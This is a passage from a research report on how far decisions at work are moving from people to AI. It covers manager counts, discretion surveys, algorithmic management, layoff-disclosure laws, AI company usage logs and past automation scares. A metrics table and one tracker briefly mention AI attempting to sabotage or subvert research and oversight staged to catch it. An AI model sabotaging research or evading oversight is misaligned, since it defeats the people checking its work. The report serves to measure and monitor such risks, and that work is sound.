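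Placing a job in the table would require a record of what the worker may refuse, up to what value, and who can overrule her, as well as a sample of past refusals showing how many changed the final outcome. Where refusals are rare, researchers could plant errors to prompt some. Job titles and descriptions aren't enough, because employers can grant powers on paper that nobody is allowed to use in practice. Asking workers how much say they have, as existing surveys of discretion do, would be cheaper but less reliable.

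Researchers would have to collect the same information about the jobs that are disappearing to distinguish the claims handlers from the telephone operators. They would also need to follow individuals from one job to the next. Autor and colleagues did this for 1940 and 1950 by linking census records, and matched about 35% of workers.

The samples would have to be large. If 2% of workers hold job titles that have appeared since 2022, a survey of 60,000 workers would reach about 1,200 of them. That is enough to estimate the share of them with real authority to within about 3 percentage points, but not enough to estimate it precisely for any one occupation.

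Even a good estimate would need careful interpretation, because authority can move from one person to another. If a city replaces 50 permit officials who had discretion with 50 checkers who have none, the classification records a loss of 50 decision roles, even if the elected council now makes the decisions.

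## Managerial headcount and discretion at work

Two existing kinds of data come close to showing what workers have the power to change, though no statistical office classifies jobs this way. Official statistics count managers, whose work is largely making decisions, and in a few long-running surveys workers report how much say they have over what they do. Manager counts are easier to get but have been a poor guide to who makes decisions. The surveys measure agency much more directly, although they run only every few years and rely on self-reports.

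### What a count of managers can show

The manager ratio is the number of managers divided by the number of employees. The span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. The two measures carry almost the same information. Everyone except the head of an organization has one boss, so the average span is roughly 1 divided by the manager ratio.

A warehouse company with 1,296 front-line workers and a span of control of 6 needs 216 supervisors, 36 managers above them, 6 above those and one head, for a total of 259 managers, or 16.7% of its staff. With a span of 12, it needs 108 supervisors, 9 managers above them and one head, for a total of 118, or 8.3%. Doubling the span removes more than half of the managers and one layer of the hierarchy.

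Software that sets shifts, hands out tasks and flags slow work could let one supervisor run a team of 12 where two supervisors each ran a team of 6. The software then makes decisions that supervisors used to make.

But the company could also double its spans by letting teams plan their own shifts, which moves decisions down the hierarchy, or by having head office write one timetable for every warehouse, which moves them up. People still make the decisions in both cases, but the ratio falls to 8.3%, as it does in the first case. If the company instead kept all 259 managers and had them read out the program's instructions, the ratio would stay the same even though the program made the decisions.

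### More than a century of American figures

Wyatt and Hecker's *Occupational changes during the 20th century* (2006) traces how the mix of American jobs changed between 1910 and 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* gives the figures for managers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007* covers the later decades, and the BLS table *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* gives the latest count.

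| Who counts as a manager | Year | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 1910 | 6.5% |
| | 2000 | 14.2% |
| Managers, older classification | 1959 | 9.4% |
| | 1969 | 8.7% |
| | 1979 | 10.0% |
| | 1989 | 12.0% |
| | 1999 | 14.3% |
| | 2007 | 14.6% |
| Management occupations, current classification | Third quarter of 2025 | 12.8% |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | 13.0% |

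The three series don't form a continuous record. The apparent fall after 2007 comes at least partly from a change in categories, because the older group probably included business specialists such as accountants, whom the current one lists separately. Adding business and financial specialists to managers gives 19.2% for 2026, so even the direction of the change since 2007 depends on whether statisticians group these specialists with managers.

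Under the current classification, the number of managers rose by about 285,000 in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 21.2 million, while total employment fell by almost 700,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also recorded a small rise in the number of managers between 2024 and 2025. New population estimates each January make comparisons between years slightly unreliable, but they are unlikely to conceal a large fall in the number of managers.

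Reclassification can change the measured share of managers more than anything employers do. When British statisticians tightened their definition of a manager around 2010, the share of workers counted as managers fell from roughly 15% to roughly 10%, even though the jobs themselves had not changed.

Employers also have reasons to call workers managers. American law lets them avoid paying overtime to managers whose salary is above a set threshold. In *Too Many Managers* (2023), the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Bugra Ozel found that job listings with managerial titles became almost five times as common just above that threshold. One of the titles, "director of first impressions", was for what amounted to a front-desk job. Official coders look at duties as well as titles, so they will catch some of these mislabelled jobs, but a company's own personnel records will still list them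 as managerial.

### Wider spans

Harter's *Span of Control* reports that the average team size in Gallup's surveys of American managers rose from 10.9 people in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, and is up by nearly half since 2013. The median has stayed at five or six, so the typical team has hardly changed. Most of the past year's rise came from a two-percentage-point increase in the share of managers with 25 or more direct reports, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise if those teams average 45 people and replaced teams of six.

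The typical manager's team has therefore barely changed, but the typical employee's team may have. Gallup finds that 37% of managers have fewer than five reports, about 29% have five to nine, 22% have 10 to 24, and 13% have at least 25. If these groups average 3, 7, 15 and 45 reports, which is plausible, the managers with at least 25 reports supervise almost half of all the employees.

The official figures imply a much smaller span. If 13.0% of workers are managers, there are 7.7 workers per manager, whereas Harter cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics ratio of about 11.5 employees per manager. The household count includes farmers who run their own land and people who manage a building or a budget but no staff. It leaves out many front-line supervisors, whom statisticians classify under sales or office work.

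A headcount also counts each manager as if they managed full-time. Gallup found that 97% of managers also do the same kind of work as their teams, and that they spend a median of 40% of their time on it. If that share rose to 60% at a company, its management hours could fall by a third with no change in the number of managers.

Some companies have deliberately removed layers of management. In 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each large division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15%. He complained that layers of managers slowed decisions, and said he wanted the people doing the work to take responsibility for more of those decisions. If that happened, Amazon moved decisions to other humans lower in the company.

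Wider spans of control may still leave fewer people able to take decisions back later, because coaching and mentoring are the first things dropped when one boss manages 12 people instead of six, as Fortune (2026) argues.

### The forecast of 1958

A falling manager ratio may not be a sign of machine control, since two management scholars forecast one in 1958. *Management in the 1980's*, by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler in the *Harvard Business Review*, predicted that over the following decades computers would lead top managers in large companies to take back more of the planning and innovation. Many middle managers' jobs would become routine, with lower status and pay, and the middle of the hierarchy would thin out.

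In the ten years after the article appeared, managers' share of American employment fell from 9.4% to 8.7%, which seemed to support the forecast. Anyone using 9% as a warning level would have raised the alarm. The share then rose for four decades. It had reached 12.0% by 1989, and because total employment had also grown, the country had more than twice as many managers as when the article appeared.

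The forecast was a false alarm about headcount, but the test is rough. The series counts all managers, so middle managers could have become scarcer while owners of small businesses and heads of new departments became more common. Computers of the 1960s could run a payroll but couldn't judge whether a supplier's excuse was believable. Current AI systems can at least attempt that, so the forecast may have been far too early rather than wrong.

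Leavitt and Whisler also predicted that people at the top would decide more and people in the middle less. A headcount can't test this, because an organization could double its number of middle managers while taking away most of the decisions they used to make.

### Where decisions went in flatter firms

In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied job descriptions and reporting lines at more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter, and more managers came to report directly to the chief executive.

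In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), Wulf found signs that chief executives of flatter companies had become more involved in decisions below them, although consultants had promised that flattening would push decisions downward. This fits Leavitt and Whisler's forecast of centralization better than their forecast about the number of managers.

Computers weren't the only reason for the restructuring. The National Academies describe American firms flattening their hierarchies in response to price competition, and in a 1993 survey, three quarters of companies named competitive pressure as the key reason for restructuring. A manager ratio that fell for this reason would wrongly suggest that machines had taken over from managers, even if it accurately reflected something about who had power over employees.

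Whether computers centralize decisions seems to depend on what they make easier. Suppose a machine operator handles the problems she understands and passes the rest up to her boss. She can solve more of them herself if software gives her better information, but she will pass more of them up if it makes asking her boss easier.

Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared the effects of information technology and communication technology on American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Information systems, such as planning software for plant managers and design software for production workers, were associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Internal networks that made communication easier were associated with less autonomy.

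So a wider span of control can accompany more human decision-making on the shop floor. AI could shift decisions toward operators by explaining faults to them, or toward head office by summarizing everything operators do. It also allows a case the study didn't cover, in which the operator passes the problem to the system and the system decides what to do.

### Asking workers how much say they have

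Surveys of discretion ask about decisions directly. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey is one of the longest-running, and Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, in *What is Happening to Participation at Work*, report its 2024 results. Interviewers ask employees how much influence they personally have over four things:

- how hard they work
- what tasks they do
- how they do them
- the quality standards they work to

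Answers are on a four-point scale, with "a great deal" at the top. Gallie and colleagues average each person's four answers, round the result, and classify those who score 4 as having high discretion.

The share of employees with high discretion fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024. With around 3,000 people in each survey, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so it can't explain the fall. However, only 32% of the people selected in 2024 took part, and they may differ from those who didn't.

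The rounding may exaggerate the fall. Someone who answers "a great deal" twice and "a fair amount" twice averages 3.5, which presumably rounds up to 4. If she lowers one answer by one step, she averages 3.25 and drops out of the group. A ten-point fall could therefore come from a tenth of employees each lowering one answer by one step. The average score would be a better indicator than the share of employees above the cutoff.

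The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline in workers' discretion to AI. Discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, held steady until 2012, then fell by 2017 and again by 2024. *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, reports that even in the latest survey round, only 20% of workers used software that incorporates AI. The latest decline was also especially marked in caring and sales jobs, which aren't obvious places for early AI use.

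The survey also measured how much say people have in decisions that affect the way they do their job. This may matter more for agency than deciding how hard to work, which isn't much of a decision role. In 2024, 74% of employees had meetings at which they could express their views on the organization, but only 28% reported "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of say. Meetings had become more common since 2017 while influence had declined, so a count of meetings, like a count of human signatures, would be a weak measure of influence.

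Influence fell most among higher-skilled staff, including managers. A manager who loses her say in how the organization works still counts as a manager in the official figures.

The main source for the rest of Europe is the European Working Conditions Survey, run by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work. The 2024 round covered 36,644 people in 35 countries (Eurofound, *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*). Interviewers asked whether people could choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods of work, and their speed. Eurofound changed the answer scale for all three questions in this round, so the answers are not comparable with those from earlier rounds (Eurofound, 2025).

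Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that since 2010, workers in the EU have become less able to apply their own ideas, less involved in improving how their workplace operates, and less able to influence it through consultation. Yet Eurofound's overall index of "skills and discretion" rose over the same period because it also covers training and the use of skills, which improved. Someone who read only the index would conclude that workers had gained control.

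### Other reasons why discretion falls

Employers can reduce workers' discretion without using machines. Gallie (2025) calls for an investigation into why British employers haven't given staff more of a say, so the causes of the decline in discretion are still unsettled, but at least three possible explanations involve only people.

Targets specify what workers should achieve and, in practice, often how they should do it. In 1998 the British government introduced a daily literacy hour in English primary schools and set out how long teachers should spend on each part of it, which shifted discretion from teachers to ministers.

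Regulation also reduces discretion at work. Since 2014, British mortgage lenders have had to follow stricter rules on checking whether borrowers can afford a loan, which leaves less to the judgment of their staff. Those staff might report less discretion in a survey, but elected politicians and their regulators chose to reduce it.

The third is closer supervision, with bosses checking work more often or requiring approval for more of it. This is harder to reconcile with wider spans, since a manager with 25 reports has less time to watch each of them. If spans widen and discretion falls in the same workplaces, then targets, rules or software have probably replaced some of the supervision. The British and American figures can't establish this, because they don't cover the same workplaces.

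Surveys can also miss a loss of agency, since people who accept every suggestion from an AI system may still report a great deal of influence.

### Management by algorithm

Algorithmic management means using software to do some or all of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work or rating performance. Its prevalence is the most direct evidence on whether managers' decisions have moved to machines, but estimates vary enormously.

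| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms with at least one tool, US | 90% |
| OECD | The same, average of four European countries | 79% |
| OECD | The same, Japan | 40% |
| European Commission study | European workplaces that automate decisions managers used to make | 25% |
| Eurofound | EU workers who report that a program decides some element of their work | 26% |

The first three figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, which is based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. Its list of 15 tools includes software that records working time, and the tools don't have to use AI. A company with electronic timesheets could therefore count as an adopter even if people make every decision. Desmarais (2025) reports the Commission's figure, which comes closer to measuring who decides. The last figure is from Eurofound's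 *A new world of work*.

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their own decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But 28% saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem, and 27% said they couldn't follow the system's logic. Managers can feel more autonomous while relying on recommendations they can't explain, so the reported gain in autonomy is weak evidence that they are deciding more.

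Workers under algorithmic management don't consistently report less influence either. Eurofound's results by sector make this clear:

| Sector, EU | Program allocates tasks | Program monitors performance | Workers who can usually influence important decisions about their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 33.7% | 35.4% | 54% |
| Transport | 25.2% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Agriculture | 5.3% | 5.6% | 62% |
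| All sectors | 16.5% | 17.6% | 46% |

Bank staff are the most likely to work under algorithmic management, but they report more influence over their work than average. Transport workers are the second most likely and report the least influence. A driver who gets his route from a screen and an analyst who gets her cases from software may both say that a program allocates their work, but the analyst probably still decides what to do with each case. These figures are sector averages, so they can't show what happens to a worker when her employer installs the software.

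The effect of AI on workers also seems to depend on whether it manages them or they use it themselves. Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* warns that software which allocates and monitors work can reduce people's sense of agency. It also reports that people who use generative AI tools themselves tend to have less monotonous work and are more likely to assess the quality of their work. This second pattern could exist because people with interesting jobs got the tools first.

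Eurofound also asked whether workers have a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision. Among the 26% for whom a program decides something, just over half do. This is one of the few large-survey questions that touch on reversibility, and the share without such a procedure would be worth tracking. However, having a procedure doesn't prove that workers can get a decision changed, because an employer could receive every complaint and change nothing.

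### When the two measures disagree

If the number of managers rises while workers and managers report less influence, the headcount is a misleading measure of agency. More people can hold managerial titles while making fewer decisions, and a title doesn't mean that its holder's vote can change the outcome. Comparing the two measures narrows the possible explanations but doesn't establish which one is correct.

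| Managers' share | Reported discretion | Plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Decisions moved down to workers |
| Falls | Falls | Decisions moved up to senior managers, or to software |
| Steady or rising | Falls | Title inflation, closer supervision, targets, or managers who pass on a system's decisions |
| Steady or rising | Rises | Probably no loss of agency, unless people are rubber-stamping without noticing |

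The second and third rows should prompt an investigation, but both also have explanations that involve only humans. Neither the British survey nor the European one can distinguish these explanations from a loss of human agency, because their questions cover how much influence a person has, not who has the rest. Adding one question would help a great deal: "If you thought a decision about your work was wrong, who could change it?" The possible answers would be the worker, her manager, someone more senior, an outside body such as a regulator, or nobody she knows of.

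A shift from the first answer to the second or third would show people losing discretion to other people. A growing share of "nobody", particularly among managers and in workplaces where software assigns the work, would be much stronger evidence of a loss of human agency. But staff might answer "nobody" because they don't know that someone elsewhere can change the system, so interviewers would need to ask the employer the same question.

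## What data exist and who holds them

Anyone can follow jobs and income through official statistics, but companies hold most of the records that show whether people still make decisions. Some of the most useful indicators have no regular data. No statistical office appears to ask who can change a decision, although the question would take up only one line of a questionnaire.

| Indicator | Holder | Frequency and delay | Coverage | Who can compute it now |
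|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quarterly, about five weeks | US nonfarm business | Anyone |
| Managers' share of jobs | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly, about three weeks | US workers | Anyone |
| Workers in new job titles | Census Bureau | Irregular; titles end in 2018 | US workers | Anyone, roughly |
| Workers' reported discretion | Skills and Employment Survey | Every five to seven years, about a year | British employees | Anyone |
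| Management by algorithm | Eurofound | Every three to six years, about a year | Workers in 35 countries | Anyone |
| Automated content moderation | European Commission | Almost continuous | Restrictions by platforms in the EU | Anyone |
| Human review of code | Code-hosting services | Continuous | Open projects | Anyone |
| Young workers' jobs in exposed occupations | ADP | Monthly, about two months | ADP's customers | Needs company records |
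| Who decides in coding sessions | Anthropic | Occasional, months | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Needs company records |
| Research that AI leads | AI companies | Occasional, weeks or months | One company at a time | Needs company records |
| Override rates and review times | Employers | Rarely published | One employer at a time | Needs company records |
| Planted errors caught | Nobody | One-off tests | A few tasks | Nobody collects it regularly |
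| Staff performance without AI | Nobody | One-off studies | A few occupations | Nobody collects it regularly |
| Options a system left out | Nobody | None | None | Nobody collects it |
| Membership of decisive coalitions | Nobody | None | None | Nobody collects it |
| Authority of workers in new jobs | Nobody | None | None | Nobody collects it |

Of the figures anyone can compute, only those on content moderation and code review come from records of individual decisions, and both cover online work. The others describe jobs, pay or what workers tell interviewers.

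Some of the missing data can't be recovered later, because tracking a change requires a starting point. If auditors first test in 2029 whether claims staff can do their jobs without AI, and find that 60% can, they won't know whether the figure in 2026 was 60% or 95%.

### Gaps in official statistics

Occupational codes don't record which decisions workers have the power to make, so a loan officer who can no longer refuse loans keeps the same code. The US Department of Labor collects more relevant data for O\*NET, its database of occupations, by asking workers how free they are to make decisions and how much those decisions affect results. But it publishes averages for each occupation and updates only some occupations each year. If a few large lenders took all discretion away from their loan officers, the national average might hardly change.

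Surveys with direct questions about discretion are run too rarely to give much warning. A change that began just after the 2024 British survey could go unnoticed until about 2030.

Survey response rates have also fallen. In the early 2010s, about nine in ten households responded to the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, and by 2025 fewer than seven in ten did. In Britain, the response rate for the equivalent survey fell below 20% in 2023, and statisticians stopped publishing some of its estimates for several months. Lower response rates can make a survey understate a problem more. If 10% of the people who respond have lost discretion, compared with 20% of those who don't, the survey will report 10%, but the true figure is 11% when nine in ten respond and 13% when seven in ten do. Weighting the answers by characteristics such as age and region helps only if people who don't respond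 resemble respondents with the same characteristics.

Survey questions about AI mostly concern adoption. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. A bakery that got a slogan from a chatbot and an insurer whose AI settles claims would both answer yes. The bureau has occasionally also asked whether AI took over tasks from employees. Those answers are more useful but still don't show who can overrule the AI.

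Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, decline to combine AI-use figures from Eurostat, the OECD and McKinsey because the surveys cover different populations and define AI use differently. They note that globally comparable data on delegated tasks, the completeness of audit logs and human overrides don't yet exist.

Better links between existing records would fill some of the gaps. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July hearing at which Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, proposed connecting businesses' answers about AI to their hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then see whether companies that adopt AI cut particular jobs, but not whether the remaining staff still make any decisions.

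### New reporting laws and bills

Most of the changes American lawmakers made or proposed in 2025 and 2026 concern layoffs. State and federal WARN Acts already require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and several states have added AI to what those notices cover. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reviews the state rules and the main federal bill.

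| Measure | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether AI is behind the layoffs | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | The same for AI and other automation, plus a quarterly state summary | Signed September 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
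| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly employer reports on AI, jobs and human oversight | Passed by the legislature; unsigned in early September 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports of AI-related layoffs to the US Labor Department | Still a bill in December 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in federal surveys, and disclosure of AI's part in mass layoffs | Still a bill at the July 2026 hearing |
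| AI Workforce Impact Study Act | A study of AI's effects on jobs since 2022 | Introduced June 2026 |

According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, California's law does not change the size of layoff that triggers a notice. The law covers automation of any sort, so a warehouse that replaces packers with conveyor belts could be counted with a law firm that replaces its researchers with AI.

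Layoff notices also miss the main effect found so far, reduced hiring of young people, because an employer doesn't have to notify anyone about a job it never advertises. New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover this by requiring publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report positions they chose not to refill because of AI, as well as employees displaced, hours cut and jobs created (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

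They would also have to report on human oversight of their AI systems, the only item in these measures that bears directly on agency. The usefulness of those reports would depend on what the state accepts as an answer. A statement that a person reviews every decision would add little, but the number of decisions reviewers changed would at least give an override rate. The governor had not yet signed the measures when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared in September.

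GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* summarizes six federal bills and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If an insurer loses a tenth of its customers, buys an AI claims system in the same year and then dismisses 200 people, even its managers may not know how many would have kept their jobs without the system. The survey questions in the PREPARE Act avoid this difficulty because they cover how people use AI at work. If the bill passes, the same surveys could also include a question about who can overrule the AI, at little extra cost.

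### What AI companies can see

AI companies have records of what people asked for and what the system did in response. Anthropic publishes summaries of its records in the Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, but a 2026 edition uses continuous sampling and provides monthly totals.

An AI classifier sorts the main product of each conversation into one of more than 30 categories. Anthropic also rates how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat service and its office agent, Cowork. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same work in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code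 session that produces a blog post has one human prompt.

This rating is one of the closest published measures of who makes the choices, but the logs cover only the session. They don't show whether someone who sent one prompt later rewrote the whole article, or whether someone who went through 13 rounds accepted every suggestion.

Each company's logs also cover only its own customers. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage of about 9,700 people, roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. If 60% of computing workers and 20% of everyone else let AI plan their work, the overall rate would be 32% in a sample with Anthropic's share of computing workers, but about 22% in the whole workforce.

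Researchers can correct for occupation by reweighting the answers, but correcting for differences between accountants who use Claude and accountants who use something else or nothing is much harder. The mix of users also changes over time. If casual users moved to a competitor, Claude's average autonomy score could rise even though nobody had changed how they used AI.

Outside researchers rarely get to design their own studies of these logs. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This is some evidence against a general loss of control, although it relies on Claude's interpretation of the conversations.

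The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages but never the conversations. A poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch without the text. The researchers tested questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories for Claude conversations.

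Anthropic could review the studies only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. The three groups are free to publish results that embarrass the company. However, Anthropic chose the groups and will decide whether to run the program again, so it could refuse to give data to another group whose question it found awkward.

### Fourteen metrics for AI research

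Detailed reporting might start with AI companies' own research, since people there are quickly handing work over to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over this research, how fast AI is improving and whether human oversight is keeping up. It also rates how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

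| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| | AI compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate |
| | Computing power needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
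| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational records | Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organizational data | Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
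| | How the company uses its computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| | Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

AI use in high-stakes decisions is the most relevant measure of human agency, but data on it are among the hardest to collect and the most sensitive. Companies could easily publish test scores and staff opinions, which show much less about who makes the decisions.

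Staff at an AI company would fill in a short survey whenever the company made a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. The possible answers include that AI generated the options people chose from, which would indicate agenda control, and that people adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes, which might indicate nominal approval. Companies would have to agree on which decisions count, and researchers might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. The answers would also reveal strategy to competitors. A company may make only 20 such decisions a year, so a rise from 4 to 8 in the number with AI-generated options could be due to chance, but an auditor could examine all 20.

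Software would record how long researchers spend writing code, designing experiments or reviewing what AI produces. Chan and colleagues suggest having AI classify the activity on each person's screen, which raises privacy concerns and misses thinking done away from the computer. Review time also needs to be compared with the amount of work under review. If a researcher goes from reviewing 50 items in 5 hours a week to 500 items in 10 hours, the time per item falls from 6 minutes to 1.2 minutes.

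Personnel departments have headcount figures, and outsiders can estimate them from sites such as LinkedIn. A company with fewer researchers has fewer people who can understand and check its AI's work. But headcount could stay high or grow until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable at the steps AI can't yet do. Funding and changes of strategy also affect headcount.

Computing's share of research spending is easy to calculate from company accounts. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, including staff, has a share of 75%. If the price of computing rises by half, the share rises to 82% without anyone handing over a decision. Larger training runs also raise the share. Data on how the company uses its computing power would help distinguish these cases, because research by AI agents shows up as internal use of finished models,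 not training.

**Permission lists** record which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human review each action needs. Companies have to settle these permissions before they deploy agents, so writing them down takes little extra work. Detailed lists could expose security weaknesses, but a summary would still be useful. Permissions may change before people's daily work does, so they could be one of the earlier of the fourteen signals. But managers may grant exceptions freely, and reviewers could approve actions with little scrutiny even where the list requires review.

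Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide figures. This would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important cases. If AI makes 5% of the major decisions at four companies and 80% at a fifth, the public would see only the average of 20%.

### How publication can spoil a measure

Once a figure has consequences, organizations have a reason to improve it without changing what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions a month and people make 100 of them. If a clerk signs 400 of the others at 20 seconds each, the reported human share rises from 10% to 50% with just over two hours' work. A minimum review time would be almost as easy to satisfy, because software could keep each file open for a minute before accepting a signature.

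Employers may already report AI-related layoffs differently depending on who collects the data. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts announced in the United States between January and November 2026. This was 21% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Yet in the year since New York began asking employers to disclose AI-related layoffs, no employer has cited AI in a notice. The state has about 6% of American jobs, so its proportional share of the cuts attributed to AI would be roughly 8,500.

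Official notices cover only larger layoffs, and the national cuts may have fallen mostly elsewhere, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a zero. Incentives could explain more of it, since employers could overstate AI's role in public announcements and understate it in official notices. Blaming AI in an announcement may make a company look efficient to investors, while blaming it in a notice may attract regulators' attention and anger staff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

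Reported job cuts that cite AI have grown 2.6-fold from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Some of the growth is probably real, but the series doesn't separate an increase in AI-related layoffs from employers' greater willingness to mention AI.

AI companies have similar reasons to adjust their figures. Chan and colleagues warn that these companies could understate automation if they feared government intervention, and suggest that independent organizations verify the results or collect the data themselves.

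Measures are harder to fake when an outsider chooses the cases and the organization doesn't know which ones they are. Planted errors and short-notice comprehension audits both work this way. A regulator could publish the method and the yearly result but keep the test cases secret, as an exam board does. Companies could still train staff to spot the usual kinds of planted error, so the cases would have to change every year.

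### Public trackers

A few websites try to track the loss of human influence as a whole. *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard of indicators and news about AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, and refers explicitly to gradual disempowerment. It conveniently brings scattered figures together, but its stated subject is AI's influence over important social functions, so it has the same weakness as adoption figures. A dashboard about agency would also need data on override rates and results from planted-error tests and drills without AI, and hardly any of those data exist.

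AI Control Tracker's *Tracking AI Control Progression* follows 12 AI systems in defense, finance, governance and infrastructure through six stages, from current dependence to complete AI dominance. Tracking individual systems is sensible because a national average can hide what happens in one ministry or bank. The scale is less convincing because it treats dependence itself as the first step toward dominance.

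The AI Dominance Monitor produces a score, where 61 to 85 is high and 86 to 100 is critical. The score is based on an AI model's analysis and data from services such as GitHub and Wikimedia. A score like this could change just because the operator switched to a newer model. To rule that out, the operator would have to run both models on the same past data and publish the difference.

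## Past false alarms and how to set a threshold

An indicator can serve as an alarm only if someone sets a warning level for it. At least three times in the past century, many Americans came to believe that machines were about to make workers unnecessary, and each time they could cite a statistic. These episodes are useful evidence of how often an indicator passes its warning level when the feared change isn't happening.

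### The 1930s

American factories produced about 50% more in 1929 than in 1919 with roughly the same number of workers. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to pass. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and many people blamed machines. As late as 1940, President Roosevelt told Congress that the country had to find jobs faster than invention could take them away.

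In 1944 unemployment was just over 1%. War production and conscription explain that figure, but unemployment also stayed below 6% in every year of the following decade, when factories had better machines than before. Machines therefore can't have been the main cause of mass unemployment in the Depression, which most economists now attribute to a collapse in spending.

Keynes himself worried more about what people would do with their free time. Nordhaus (2017) notes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that almost a century later, people show no sign of having had enough of goods or leisure.

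### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On March 22, 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum about weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for the combination of computers and automatic machinery. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* lists the writer Michael Harrington, the economist Ben Seligman and the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin among the signatories. The signatories predicted that machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with little human help, and that jobs would disappear, along with the main way people earned a claim on what the economy produced.

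The alarm was based on productivity statistics. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that output per hour had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 but by 3.6% a year from 1960 to 1963. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, Seligman calculated that, with 60 million people in the private labor force, this growth meant the country would need 2.1 million new jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work.

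The calculation was correct, but output grew faster than Seligman feared. Between 1964 and 1969 it rose by almost 5% a year, employment rose by more than 8 million, and unemployment fell from 5.2% to 3.5%. The last three years of Harrington's figures were also a poor guide to the trend, because they covered the recovery from a recession, when productivity usually grows quickly. Productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s.

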